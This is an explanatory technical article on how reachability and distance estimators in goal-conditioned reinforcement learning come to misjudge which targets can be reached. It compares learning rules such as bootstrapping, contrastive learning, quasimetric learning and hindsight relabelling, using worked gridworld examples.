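# Wrong beliefs about which targets can be reached in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

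## What is a reachability estimate, and when is it wrong?

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, one agent learns to reach many different targets, such as positions in a building or arrangements of objects on a table. The agent usually also learns an estimator, a function that takes the agent's current state and a target and returns a number for how far away the target is or how likely the agent is to reach it. The agent uses this number to choose its next action and, in many designs, to choose which target to pursue. The estimator makes a false positive when it rates an unreachable target as reachable or a distant one as near, and a false negative when it rates a reachable target as unreachable.

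### Agents, policies and targets

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It takes an action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a function giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, and a probability distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that each state must contain everything about the past that affects the future, so that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action.

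A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode runs from a starting state to a terminal one, and its record is called a trajectory. Most agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, with the discount γ a little below 1. Zhao uses the example of a navigation task with a single reward of 1 on arrival. A detour doesn't change the return without discounting, but with discounting each wasted step lowers it, so the value of a state gives information about its distance from the target.

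In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy takes the target as a second input. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) treats a target as a set of states together with an indicator function, which returns 1 when the agent's state belongs to the set and 0 otherwise. "Stand on this square" and "be anywhere in the next room" are both targets under this definition.

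Reachability estimators commonly learn by bootstrapping, which means updating the estimate at one state from the estimate at the next. Suppose an agent's target is estimated to be 9 steps away. The agent takes one step, and the new estimate is 5. The first estimate should then have been about 6, so training moves it toward 6. Bootstrapping lets the agent learn about a trip without completing it, but any error in the second estimate passes into the first.

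Training also needs examples of the agent reaching its target, which an untrained agent rarely does. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced hindsight relabelling in 2017, as hindsight experience replay, to address this. It trains on a recorded step as if the intended target had been a different one, usually a state the agent reached later. Every trajectory then provides examples of the agent reaching a target, even when it missed the original one.

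The distance from one state to another need not equal the distance back. For example, in a gridworld with two rooms, A and B, an agent moves one cell at a time and can pass from A to B through a door that locks behind it. Every recorded trajectory goes from A to B, and none returns. Researchers have built similar test worlds. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) uses one gridworld with isolated rooms and another with a trap room, which the agent can enter by accident and where marked tiles allow movement in only one direction. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (Steccanella, Evans and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid where the agent can pick up a key but never drop it. *Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with a Planning Quasi-Metric* (2020) gives one-way streets, irreversible physical changes and the inertia of a robot as real-world examples.

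### Arrival time and three ways to estimate it

Fix a policy, a starting state s and a target g. The arrival time D(s, g) is the first time step at which the agent is in the target. It is a random variable, because the policy and the environment may both involve chance, and it is infinite in any run in which the agent never arrives. Zhao and colleagues define the τ-feasibility of g from s as the probability of arriving within τ steps:

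P(D(s, g) ≤ τ) = P(D(s, g) = 1) + P(D(s, g) = 2) + … + P(D(s, g) = τ).

A target is τ-feasible when the probability of reaching it within τ steps is above zero. If the agent starts in A and takes the shortest route to a cell of B that is 12 steps away, the cell is 12-feasible but 11-infeasible. As τ grows without limit, the probability becomes that of ever reaching the target.

An estimator can return the expected number of steps to the target, E[D], which is how *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) interprets its learned value. This estimate is fragile. A policy that arrives in 10 steps in 99 runs out of 100, but gets permanently stuck in the other run, has an infinite expected arrival time, as does a policy that never arrives. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) uses the example of climbing Mount Everest. Every route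 carries some risk of death, so if death has infinite cost, the expected cost is infinite for careful and reckless plans alike. Steccanella and colleagues avoid the infinity by estimating the minimum action distance, the smallest number of steps in which arrival has a nonzero probability. This is a lower bound on the number of steps needed, and in a stochastic environment it can be small even when a quick arrival is very unlikely.

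A second form is the discounted value, E[γᴰ], where γᴰ counts as 0 if the agent never reaches the target. Yang and colleagues show that this is exactly the agent's value when it receives a reward of 1 on arrival and the episode then ends. The discounted value always lies between 0 and 1, and it mixes speed with reliability, which *Dream What I Can* (2026) warns is also true of its own score. With γ = 0.99, the value is 0.452 both for a target that the agent always reaches in 79 steps and for one that it reaches in 10 steps half the time and otherwise never reaches.

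A high value nonetheless implies something about probability. Runs that arrive by step n add at most 1 each to the average, and later arrivals add at most γⁿ⁺¹, from which Yang and colleagues derive the bound

P(D ≤ n) ≥ V − γⁿ⁺¹,

where V is the discounted value. For V = 0.452 the bound guarantees a chance of at least 32% of arriving within 200 steps. That is well below the true figures of 100% and 50% in the two cases above, but it is not empty.

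The third form is the probability itself, P(D ≤ τ), for some chosen τ. Zhao and colleagues train their estimator to output a histogram of arrival times, which gives the probability for every τ up to the histogram's length. This separates speed from reliability, but requires a longer output and a fixed horizon.

### "No policy arrives" and "this policy does not arrive"

Because D(s, g) depends on the policy, "unreachable" can mean either that a particular policy can never reach the target from s or that no policy can. Kolobov and colleagues take the highest probability of ever reaching the target from a state under any policy, and call the state a dead end if that probability is zero. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) gives separate names to dead ends for one policy and dead ends for every policy.

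A policy's distance to a target can be infinite even when the target is one step away. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023) gives an example with three states in a ring, where one action stays put and the other moves to the next state. If the target is the first state and the policy stays put in the third, it never arrives. Likewise, an agent that circles in room A and never tries the door has an infinite arrival time for all of B, but only because of how it behaves. An agent in B can't reach any part of A whatever it does, so its arrival time there is infinite under every policy.

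Estimators differ in which of these quantities they learn. The histogram of Zhao and colleagues describes the agent's own policy as it evolves. So does the estimate in contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains the estimator to tell states that followed a given action from states drawn from other trajectories. *ViSA* (Nakamura, Yamanokuchi and colleagues, 2026) describes the contrastive estimate as the discounted share of future time that the current policy spends at the target, and argues that it becomes inaccurate for states the policy could reach but rarely visits. According to *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), contrastive learning on data from another policy recovers that policy's distances, not the optimal ones.

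Other estimators are meant to predict how well the best policy can reach a target. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) defines the optimal value as the supremum over all policies, and *Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with a Planning Quasi-Metric* approaches such an optimum by bootstrapping from the next action with the smallest estimated distance. These estimators may not reach the optimum, because they still learn from the steps in the data.

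Whether a reachability estimate is wrong depends on whether it is meant to describe one policy or all possible policies. For the agent that circles in A, an estimator of its policy is right to return "never" for a cell in B. But if a planner takes that output to mean that no policy can reach B, and removes B from its list of targets, it has made a false negative. "Unreachable", without qualification, means that no policy can reach the target.

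That definition still leaves open how reliably the agent must be able to reach the target. Zhao and colleagues call a target feasible if the probability of arrival is above zero, while Yang and colleagues require a policy that arrives in bounded expected time. If the door from B back to A opens on only one push in a thousand and the agent can keep pushing, room A is reachable under both definitions, after a thousand pushes on average. If a failed push ends the episode, A is still feasible under the first definition but unreachable under the second.

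### Three kinds of target

Targets can come from a user, the agent's own records, or a generator, which is a learned model that proposes targets or imagined next states to a planner. A generator can propose targets or states that the agent will never encounter. Zhao and colleagues sort single-state targets into three disjoint classes called G.0, G.1 and G.2.

| Kind of target | Definition | In the two-room world | Error it invites |
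|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable (G.0) | Some policy arrives from the present state | A cell of B, for an agent in A | False negative, or a wrong distance |
| Nonexistent (G.1) | The environment contains no such state, so no policy arrives from anywhere | A picture of the agent standing inside a wall | False positive |
| Currently unreachable (G.2) | A real state, but no policy arrives from where the agent now is | A cell of A, for an agent in B | False positive |

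Whether a real state is currently unreachable depends on where the agent is. An agent that starts in A can reach a cell there until the door locks. An agent that begins its episode in B can never reach that cell. Zhao and colleagues remark that researchers easily overlook real but unreachable states, because they exist only in certain environments and because most work on the errors of generative models ignores the starting state. Partly to study these states, they built a gridworld in which the agent can never put down a sword or a shield.

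A false negative makes an agent give up a good target and may lead it to choose a riskier one. A false positive makes the agent pursue a target it cannot reach, and in a planner that connects states into a map, it adds a shortcut that does not exist. Planners commonly score a target by adding the rewards collected on the way to the value of what follows arrival, but this second value has no correct answer when the target is a state that does not exist in the environment.

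When a target is a set of states, its members may belong to different classes. Zhao and colleagues prove that removing all the unreachable and nonexistent members leaves the set's τ-feasibility unchanged. A target consisting of a row of cells that runs through both rooms is therefore reachable from B, because some of its cells are in B. A set is unreachable only if the agent can reach none of its states. This matters in practice because a target in learned, numerical form may correspond to any number of unintended, nonexistent states, which do no harm as long as the set also includes at least one reachable state.

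### Why far and impossible look alike

With a discount of 0.99, a target 10 steps away has a value of 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904, a target 500 steps away has a value of 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.0066, and an unreachable target has a value of 0. The near and far targets differ by about 0.90, while the far and unreachable targets differ by less than 0.01. An estimator that overestimates the value of an unreachable target by 0.01 therefore gives it the same value as a target about 458 steps away.

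The other forms do no better. The table's figures are correct for an agent that always takes the shortest route, except in the step-count column, where the values come from an exact calculation that has not yet finished.

| True distance | Discounted value, γ = 0.99 | Discounted cost of 1 per step | Step count after 100 rounds, starting from 0 | Probability of arrival within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
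| 10 steps | 0.904 | 9.6 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 steps | 0.366 | 63.4 | 100 | 1 |
| 500 steps | 0.0066 | 99.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Never | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The cost column matters because many systems give the agent a reward of −1 for each step before arrival instead of a positive reward at the end. *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, flips the sign of a learned, non-positive value and uses the result as a reachability cost. With discounting, such a cost levels off at 1/(1 − γ), here 100, and the cost of the 500-step target is within 1% of that limit. With a lower discount factor, the cost levels off at shorter distances. *Dream What I Can* uses 0.95, which gives a target 100 steps away a value of only 0.0059.

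Without a discount, the true step count is 500 for a target 500 steps away and infinite for an unreachable one, but no finite calculation can produce an infinite count by adding steps. The standard method, value iteration, repeatedly updates every state, setting its count to 1 plus the lowest count among its possible successors. If all counts start at zero, the count for an unreachable target rises by 1 per sweep indefinitely. After 100 sweeps it is 100, the same as for any target 100 or more steps away. Kolobov and colleagues point out that value iteration therefore fails to converge when dead ends exist, and in 2012 they knew of no general way to detect which counts were diverging.

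An estimate with a fixed horizon cannot distinguish a target beyond that horizon from one that can never be reached. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the histogram has 16 bins. The first 15 hold the probabilities of arriving at steps 1 to 15, and the last holds the probability of everything else, so the correct output is the same for a cell 40 steps away and a cell that doesn't exist.

Assigning a large finite cost K to unreachable targets can still rank states wrongly. Kolobov and colleagues construct a state whose only action costs ε(K + 1), leads to the target with a small probability ε, and otherwise leads to a dead end with penalty K. The expected cost of this state is K + ε, so it ranks below a dead end even though the target can be reached from it. Raising K does not fix this. Their solution is to let the agent give up, at a cost of K, wherever the expected cost reaches K.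 This deliberately treats very distant and unreachable targets alike, which is often reasonable for an agent with a limited number of steps. It is a problem when the agent needs to tell the two apart, for instance to decide whether more practice could help.

### How researchers establish an error

Judging whether an estimate is wrong requires the true answer. In a small world with known rules, dynamic programming can calculate that answer exactly by working through every state and every possible transition. It gives the distribution of D(s, g) for a given policy, and the shortest distance or the highest probability of arrival for the best policy. Steccanella and colleagues observe that in a finite world, finding the minimum action distance is a shortest-path problem on a directed graph, which the Floyd–Warshall algorithm solves for all pairs of states at once.

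Exact methods can also give wrong estimates. Suppose a program computes the best chance of getting from each cell of B into room A by repeatedly giving every cell the highest figure among the cells it can move to. If all figures start at 0, they stay at 0, which is correct. If they start at 1, they stay at 1 because each cell in B has a neighbour with a figure of 1, and the program wrongly reports that escape is certain. Kolobov and colleagues note that the true probability is only one of the solutions at which such a calculation can stop, and their algorithm adds a step that finds and removes closed loops of cells like those in B.

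What an error figure means depends on what the estimate is compared with and how the error is scored. Zhao and colleagues compare the estimated average arrival time with the true one under the agent's policy at that stage of training, and they clip the distances so that infinite values do not dominate the comparison. A low error means that the estimate is accurate for that policy, even if a better policy would arrive sooner. Steccanella and colleagues instead compare estimated distances with the shortest ones. They report the correlation between the two and how much their ratio varies from pair to pair. Neither score can be calculated with an infinite true distance unless the experimenter replaces it with a cap, so a good result is mainly evidence about reachable pairs. Yang and colleagues count how often the agent selects an unreachable target in the two gridworlds where they know the reachable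 set exactly. This count includes only errors that change the agent's behaviour.

Computing exact reachability is infeasible in larger and continuous environments. Steccanella and colleagues approximate it for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with the shortest path through the maze's grid, which accounts for the walls but not for how the robot walks. The alternative is to have the agent try to reach the target repeatedly. Successes are stronger evidence than failures. One success proves that the target is reachable, so it can expose a false negative. If a trajectory passes through one state at step i and another at a later step j, the shortest distance from the first to the second is at most j − i.

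Failures prove much less. If an agent makes 20 independent attempts and never arrives, its success rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, since 0.86 to the power of 20 is about 0.05. Getting that limit below 1% takes 299 failures in a row, and even then it applies only to the policy that made the attempts. To show that a rating is a false positive in the strict sense, one has to know something about the environment itself, such as that the door has no handle on the inside. The records from the two rooms are not enough to show this, because trajectories would all go from A to B if the door were one-way, or if it were an ordinary door and no agent had ever tried to go back.

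## Which learning rules can correct a wrong estimate?

Suppose the agent is in room B, the door to room A has locked behind it, and the estimator predicts that a cell in A is three steps away. Whether more training corrects this false positive depends on the learning rule and on whether training ever uses that pair of state and target. If training never uses the pair, only updates to other pairs can change its estimate, for better or worse, because a neural network computes all its estimates from the same weights. The main learning rules are regression on observed travel times, bootstrapping, contrastive learning and quasimetric learning.

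### Regression on observed travel times

The simplest rule takes two states from one trajectory, at step i and a later step j, and trains the estimator to output the recorded travel time between them, j − i. This number, toward which each update moves the estimate, is called the label. With a squared-error loss, the estimate settles at the average of the recorded travel times. If three trajectories go from a cell of A to a cell of B in 12, 14 and 40 steps, the estimate settles at 22, although a 12-step route exists.

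No pair gets the label "never", because a trip that no agent completed contributes no example. The network therefore has no training example for a state in B and a target in A. Since all its labels were ordinary step counts, it will probably output an ordinary step count for this pair too. More trips from A to B would not supply the missing label.

The rule does have the advantage of never copying an error from another estimate. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) make this point in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* about Monte Carlo methods, which learn from the complete return of each run. A Monte Carlo method can also learn that a target is never reached if it gives a discounted value of 0 to every run that misses the target. But then someone has to decide when a run has missed, and an unfinished run looks the same.

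### Bootstrapping

The rule that Zhao and colleagues use for distances updates the estimate after every step from a state s to the next state s′:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g).

The estimate on the right is set to 0 if s′ is in the target, and to infinity if s′ is a terminal state outside it. All information about success and failure comes from these two cases, and the rule passes it back one step at a time. The agent can train on any recorded step with any target, including targets the trajectory never reached. For example, it can train on a step within B with a cell of A as the target.

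When a step ends the episode, for example because the agent walks into lava, the label is immediately infinite. Estimates in room B are harder to correct because nothing there ends the episode. A simplified version of the room has two states that lead only to each other. Both start with a false estimate of 3 for the same target in A, and all estimates are capped at 16. Each sweep updates both states from their old values, so the first sweep raises the estimates to 1 + 3 = 4, the second raises them to 5, and they reach 16 after 13 sweeps. In practice, an update moves the estimate only a fraction of the way to its label. With a step size of 0.1, each update adds 0.1, so the correction takes about 130 updates per state.

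The discounted rule is V(s, g) ← γV(s′, g), with a value of 1 when the agent reaches the target and 0 at a terminal state that is not the target. In the two-state room, each sweep therefore multiplies a false value by γ.

| False estimate in the two-state room | Point at which it counts as corrected | Full sweeps | Updates per state at step size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance 3, capped at 16 | Reaches 16 | 13 | About 130 |
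| Value 0.9, γ = 0.99 | Falls below 0.1 | 219 | About 2,200 |
| Value 0.9, γ = 0.95 | Falls below 0.1 | 43 | About 440 |

The discounted rule also adds one step to the implied distance with every sweep, so it is not really slower. With γ = 0.99, a value of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of about 10 steps and a value of 0.1 to about 229, so the climb takes longer than it does with a cap of 16. A low cap or a low discount factor therefore corrects false positives faster, but it also makes distant, reachable targets look impossible.

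A false negative, by contrast, lasts for as many sweeps as the target is steps away, provided the data contain every step of the route. Those steps may come from different trajectories, which bootstrapping can stitch together. If every estimate starts at 16 and the target is really 3 steps away, the first sweep lowers the estimate to 1 for the state next to the target, the second lowers it to 2 for the state before that, and the third lowers it to 3 for the starting state.

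A saturated estimate can also come from the definition of the target. In *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) trained a bootstrapped distance estimate, capped at a maximum horizon, on recordings of a robot arm moving a cube. When the target was an exact copy of a recorded state, the estimate stayed near the maximum throughout a successful run, even as the cube arrived at its place. They attribute this to the exact match also requiring variables irrelevant to the task, such as the arm's pose and velocities. The high estimate may have been reasonable for the exact state, but it was a false negative for the cube's position. When they trained the estimator on sets of states and specified only the cube's position as the target, the estimate fell as the cube approached. Despite the nearly flat estimate, agents trained on exact states still placed the cube in 65%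 of test episodes, compared with 100% for agents trained on sets.

### A histogram of arrival times

Zhao and colleagues train their histogram of arrival times with the same bootstrapped rule, using the C51 architecture that Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2017. To make the label for s, the rule takes the histogram at s′ and moves every bin one place to the right, and whatever passes the end joins the last bin. If s′ belongs to the target, all the probability goes into bin 1. If s′ is a terminal state outside the target, all of it goes into the last bin. A small version with five bins works like this:

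| | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 or more, or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram at the next state | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Label for the present state | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Probability of arrival by this step | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Not known |

The bottom row is the running sum of the row above it, so one output gives the arrival probability for every horizon up to 4. Zhao and colleagues also use these bins to compute the expected discount that a planner needs, by replacing each arrival time t with γ^t and taking the average. If the planner abandons a target after τ steps, they assign γ^τ to all later bins.

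In the two-state room, a histogram with all its probability on step 3 moves into the last of 16 bins after 13 sweeps, just as the single number did. Estimates for shorter horizons become correct sooner. For example, the probability of arriving within 5 steps is 0 after three sweeps. In general, the probability of arriving within τ steps depends on the next state's probability of arriving within τ − 1 steps, so under a fixed policy an inherited error is gone after at most τ sweeps.

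For a horizon of one step, the label depends only on whether the next state belongs to the target, not on any other estimate. Zhao and colleagues use this bin, bin 1, in their version of Dyna, a planning method that trains its value estimates on imagined steps. If bin 1 holds little probability for an imagined next state, the agent discards that step.

Training with the histogram still has to sample the pair, because each update on an impossible target raises the estimates for that target only from the starting states in the sample. Zhao and colleagues checked the estimator against exact answers in gridworlds, using targets made up of several states, and found that the estimates converged. They also added the estimator to existing planners, but they changed the mix of training pairs at the same time, so those comparisons are weaker evidence about the histogram itself.

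### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning replaces the step count with a yes-or-no question: did g come later in the same trajectory as s, or is it a random draw from the dataset? If both kinds of example are equally common, the score that minimises the usual classification loss is

C(s, g) = p₊(g | s) / (p₊(g | s) + p(g)),

where p₊(g | s) is how often g turns up as a later state for s, and p(g) is how often it turns up in a random draw. If g follows s ten times as often as chance would suggest, the best score is 10/11, or about 0.91. If g never follows s, the best score is 0.

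This rule can therefore learn that a target can never be reached, without a chain of sweeps. Whenever a random draw pairs a state of B with a cell of A, the label is negative, so each such draw lowers any falsely high estimate for that pair, whatever the estimates for neighbouring states are.

But it learns that g never followed s in the data. Say one trajectory runs from a corner of A to the door in 6 steps and ends there, and another starts at the door and reaches a table in B in 4 steps. No trajectory contains both the corner and the table, so the loss is lowest when that pair's score is 0, and further training moves the score closer to this false negative. Bootstrapping would first learn that the table is 4 steps from the door and then that it is 10 steps from the corner. A network may still score the pair above 0 because the corner resembles cells nearer the door, but training pushes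 that score down.

Wang, Torralba and colleagues, in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, compared several learning rules on MountainCar, a task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. They collected data with random actions and divided the car's positions and velocities into a 160 × 160 grid so that they could compute exact distances. The values learned by the contrastive method mostly resembled those of the random policy and missed the boundaries between easy and hard starts under a good policy.

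On nine different targets, the contrastive agent scored 54 on a scale where full knowledge of the dynamics gives 100, with a standard deviation of 33 between runs. Q-learning, the standard bootstrapped method, scored 22 with hindsight relabelling, and quasimetric learning scored 86. Bootstrapping can stitch, but that alone did not make it the better rule here. Wang and colleagues cite its slow convergence, which is consistent with the sweep counts above.

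### Quasimetric learning

A quasimetric is a distance that may differ between the way there and the way back. It is never negative, it is zero from a state to itself, and it obeys the triangle inequality d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). Optimal travel costs always have these properties, since a detour through y can't be cheaper than the best route. Wang and colleagues build the properties into the network and train it to

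maximise the average of d(s, g) over sampled pairs, subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every observed step.

Wang and colleagues compare this maximisation to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The objects stop when the shortest chain goes taut, so the distance between them is that chain's length. If 12 recorded steps lead from a cell of A to a cell of B, the triangle inequality limits the distance to 12, and the maximisation raises it to 12 unless a shorter recorded path exists. The steps can come from different trajectories, so this rule also stitches. Wang and colleagues prove that the method recovers the exact optimal distances when the environment is deterministic, the samples cover it well enough and the search runs over all quasimetrics. They prove a similar result, with a small error, for a network that can approximate any quasimetric but not match it exactly.

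No chain leads from B to A, so nothing limits the estimated distance, and training raises it every time the pair is sampled. The correct distance is infinite, but the definition allows only finite distances, so the network cannot output the correct value and the estimate has no natural stopping point. Wang and colleagues reduce the influence of distances that are already large, because otherwise the network's weights keep growing and training slows down. The estimate for an impossible target therefore ends up as some large number. The same happens with an ordinary door that no agent ever tried to go back through, but there the estimate is a false negative because the agent could have gone back.

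The triangle inequality also spreads errors. Suppose each room is a 5 × 5 grid of cells, and the network wrongly estimates that it takes only 2 steps to get from cell b in room B to cell a in room A. Its estimate from a state 3 steps before b to a target 4 steps beyond a can then be at most 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 steps. This one error limits the estimates for all 625 pairs from B to A to 8 + 2 + 8 = 18 steps, including pairs that training never samples.

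The correction can spread the same way. When training pushes apart any of the 625 pairs, the limits on ordinary steps keep the legs within each room from lengthening, so the false link has to lengthen instead. The other rules have no built-in way to correct the link using pairs that share only part of a route. The correction fails if the false link comes from a recorded step, such as a single lucky push through a door that is nearly always locked, because the limit on that step permanently keeps the distance short.

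In practice, Wang and colleagues enforce the limits on average over the data, not for each step, which could allow an error in the other direction. Suppose the allowed mean squared excess is 0.01 and the step through the doorway makes up one in 10,000 recorded steps. The network could then exceed the limit on that step by 10 without breaking the average limit. This would improve the objective by increasing the estimated length of every trip from A to B. Reachable targets behind a rarely crossed bottleneck could therefore look too far away.

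The limits also cover only recorded steps. Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability*, note that the network has to infer how distances change along all other feasible movements. For example, a vehicle that can't slide sideways can still end up slightly to one side if it turns, drives forward, turns back and reverses. It can therefore move sideways over any finite time, but not at any instant. To account for this, they use everything the agent can reach within a short time to limit how fast the estimated distance may change, and they add a separate condition at walls. They contrast this with an earlier method that assumed equal speed in all directions and had no explicit condition at walls.

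Putting a quasimetric network inside a bootstrapped method doesn't give the same guarantees. An agent might be able to get from the corner to the door, and from the door to the table, yet walk in circles when told to go from the corner to the table. Its distances are then 6, 4 and infinity, which breaks the triangle inequality. Wang and colleagues prove that the distances of a fixed policy need not form a quasimetric, and when they don't, the network cannot represent them. They argue that bootstrapped methods pass through such policies on the way to the best one.

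### Why repeated updates can leave an error in place

The two-state room has no choice of action and stores each estimate separately. Real estimators have neither simplification, and both make errors last longer.

Bootstrapping from the best next action favours distance estimates that are too low. Suppose four neighbours are all 10 steps from the target, but their estimates are 8, 9, 11 and 12. The errors average to zero, but the rule uses the 8 and gives the present state an estimate of 9, where 11 would be correct. In a closed room, this selection also spreads a single mistake. Suppose every cell of room B has the capped estimate of 16 for a target in A, except one cell with an estimate of 3. After one sweep, that cell's neighbours have an estimate of 4. After the next, cells further out have a 5, and the error fills much of the room before the estimates reach the cap. A rule that averages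 over four equally likely moves would give a neighbour 13.75 instead of 4 after the first sweep.

A common remedy is to train two estimators and use the less favourable estimate. Vélez García and colleagues do this to compute labels, and Wang and colleagues do it to train a policy. This approach counteracts the selection of favourable errors but shifts mistakes toward false negatives.

Shared weights cause a different problem, which can be shown with a network that has a single weight w. Suppose the network encodes a reachable pair and an impossible pair almost alike, so its estimate is w for the reachable pair and 0.9w for the impossible one. The correct values are 0.9 and 0, and nine out of ten updates use the reachable pair. If the label for the impossible pair were 0, w would settle where the updates from the two pairs cancel out on average, leaving the estimate for the impossible pair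 at about 0.74.

Bootstrapping does worse. If the target is also unreachable from the next state, and that state has the same encoding, the label for the impossible pair is 0.99 times its current estimate. Each update on that pair therefore moves the estimate toward a value only 1% lower, and the updates on the reachable pair undo the change. The estimate settles at about 0.81, almost the same as if training never used the impossible pair. Even if nine in ten updates used the impossible pair, the estimate would still be about 0.75. A real network has many weights and can learn to encode the two pairs differently, which this example rules out. But the example shows why sampling a pair may not be enough when each sample corrects the estimate so weakly.

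### Time limits recorded as failures

Most training runs cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps so that the agent can start again somewhere else. If the program records the cut-off as a terminal state, the bootstrapped rule computes the label as if the agent will never reach the goal. Pardo and colleagues call this a common mistake. They correct it by ending the calculation only at terminations that belong to the environment. At a cut-off, they use the ordinary label, r + γV(s′), where r is the reward for the step. For distances, the label at a cut-off is 1 + D(s′, g), as at any other step.

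The mistake can create large false negatives. Suppose each step has a 1 in 50 chance of being the last before a cut-off, and the estimator doesn't receive the time as an input. Every step that doesn't reach the target then multiplies the value by 0.98 as well as by γ = 0.99. A target 50 steps away should have a value of 0.605 but gets about 0.22, the correct value for a target almost 150 steps away.

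Pardo and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated ball that pushes a cube to one target position after another. They trained agents in episodes of 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and tested them over 1,000 steps. Agents with the correction reached far more targets than agents without it. Pardo and colleagues then repeated an earlier gridworld experiment in which a larger memory of past steps had badly slowed learning. Cut-offs stay in memory after the behaviour that led to them has changed, so old failures continue to conflict with new experience. With the correction, memory size made almost no difference. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant gains from the same change on simulated walking robots, mainly on those that often reached the time limit. The walking tasks measure total reward, so these results support the general method more than any claim about reachability.

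When the time limit is part of the task, the opposite error appears. In another gridworld from Pardo and colleagues, the agent has three steps to reach a corner worth 50 or a corner worth 20, and every move carries a penalty of 1. Without the remaining time as an input, the estimator averages over early and late visits to each cell, so it assigns value to cells from which the agent cannot reach a corner in time. By their formula, a cell four moves from the 50-point corner gets a value of about 12, although no episode is long enough to get there. This agent always headed for the nearest corner, even when it had too little time. An agent given the remaining time stayed where it was in such cases and avoided the penalty.

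Correcting the labels at cut-offs can also slow the removal of a false belief. An agent locked in B can't reach a target in A, so "never" is the right label even if it comes from a time limit. In the two-state room, with a 1 in 50 chance of a cut-off, labelling cut-offs "never" would bring the false value of 0.9 below 0.1 after 73 sweeps instead of 219. The corrected label depends on the estimate at the state where the episode stopped, and Pardo and colleagues stress that bootstrapping there needs reliable predictions. They recommend varied starting states so that the agent explores enough to make them.

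### Delusional bias

Bootstrapping can also cause delusional bias, which Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier named in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018). Q-learning computes each label by assuming the best action at the next state. It chooses that action separately for every update, and a network with limited capacity may be unable to represent all those choices at once.

Suppose the agent must turn left at the first junction and right at the second to reach its target, but the network can only represent policies that make the same turn at both. When the current policy turns right, an update gives a high value to turning left at the first junction, based on a right turn at the second. Later, when the policy turns left, another update passes that high value back to the start of the route. The value at the start is now based on turning left and then right, which no policy the network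 can represent will do.

Lu and colleagues show that such inconsistent labels can cause overestimates, underestimates, instability and divergence. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) relates the bias to an older finding that methods that alternate between estimating values and choosing the best action can switch between policies forever.

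Lu and colleagues' method keeps several sets of estimates, each with a record of the action choices behind it, and allows only updates that agree with that record. They prove that this removes the bias. In *ConQUR*, Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020) point out that the method is impractical for large networks because it stores values in tables and needs exact tests of consistency. *ConQUR* instead adds a penalty whenever an action's value exceeds that of the action assumed in an earlier label. On Atari games, the penalty alone improved both standard Q-learning and a variant with two estimators. Adding a search over alternative action choices sometimes improved the results much further.

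Zhao and colleagues also use the word "delusion", but for wrong estimates of whether a target is feasible. In the junction example, the target is reachable because some policy turns left and then right. The estimate is wrong only about what this particular network can do, and a more flexible network could make it true. By contrast, no policy can reach a cell of A from B. The action choices behind a false estimate for such a cell may be consistent, and the two-state room has only one action in each state, so neither a larger network nor a consistency penalty would correct the estimate of 3.

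## Why does learning from lucky outcomes make risky targets look reliable?

Hindsight relabelling takes new targets from the states the agent happened to reach, which skews the training data when chance influences where an action leads. When an attempt reaches a target g, relabelling adds extra examples of reaching g, but when it misses, the extra examples are for whatever state the agent reached instead. The data then contain too few failures for g, so the estimator learns that g is easier to reach than it is. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) calls this a survivorship bias.

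### How relabelling undercounts failures

Suppose an action reaches g in one step with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the agent stuck somewhere else for the rest of the episode. An agent aiming for g takes this action 100 times and reaches g 10 times. The training program stores each attempt once with g as the target and four more times with the state the agent reached as the target.

| | Samples with target g | Successes among them |
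|---|---|---|
| All 100 attempts, stored as they were | 100 | 10 |
| The 10 successes, relabelled four times each | 40 | 40 |
| The 90 failures, relabelled four times each | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 140 | 50 |

The estimate for g is 50/140, or 0.36, although the true probability is 0.1. The failed attempts also produce 360 relabelled samples, but these count as successes at other targets. For a success probability p and k relabelled copies of each attempt, the estimate is

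p(1 + k) / (1 + kp).

This is correct only when p is 0 or 1. More attempts don't reduce the error, because 100,000 of them would give the same proportions, and more copies increase it. Schramm and colleagues give 4 and 8 as the usual values of k, and with k = 8 the estimate rises to 0.5.

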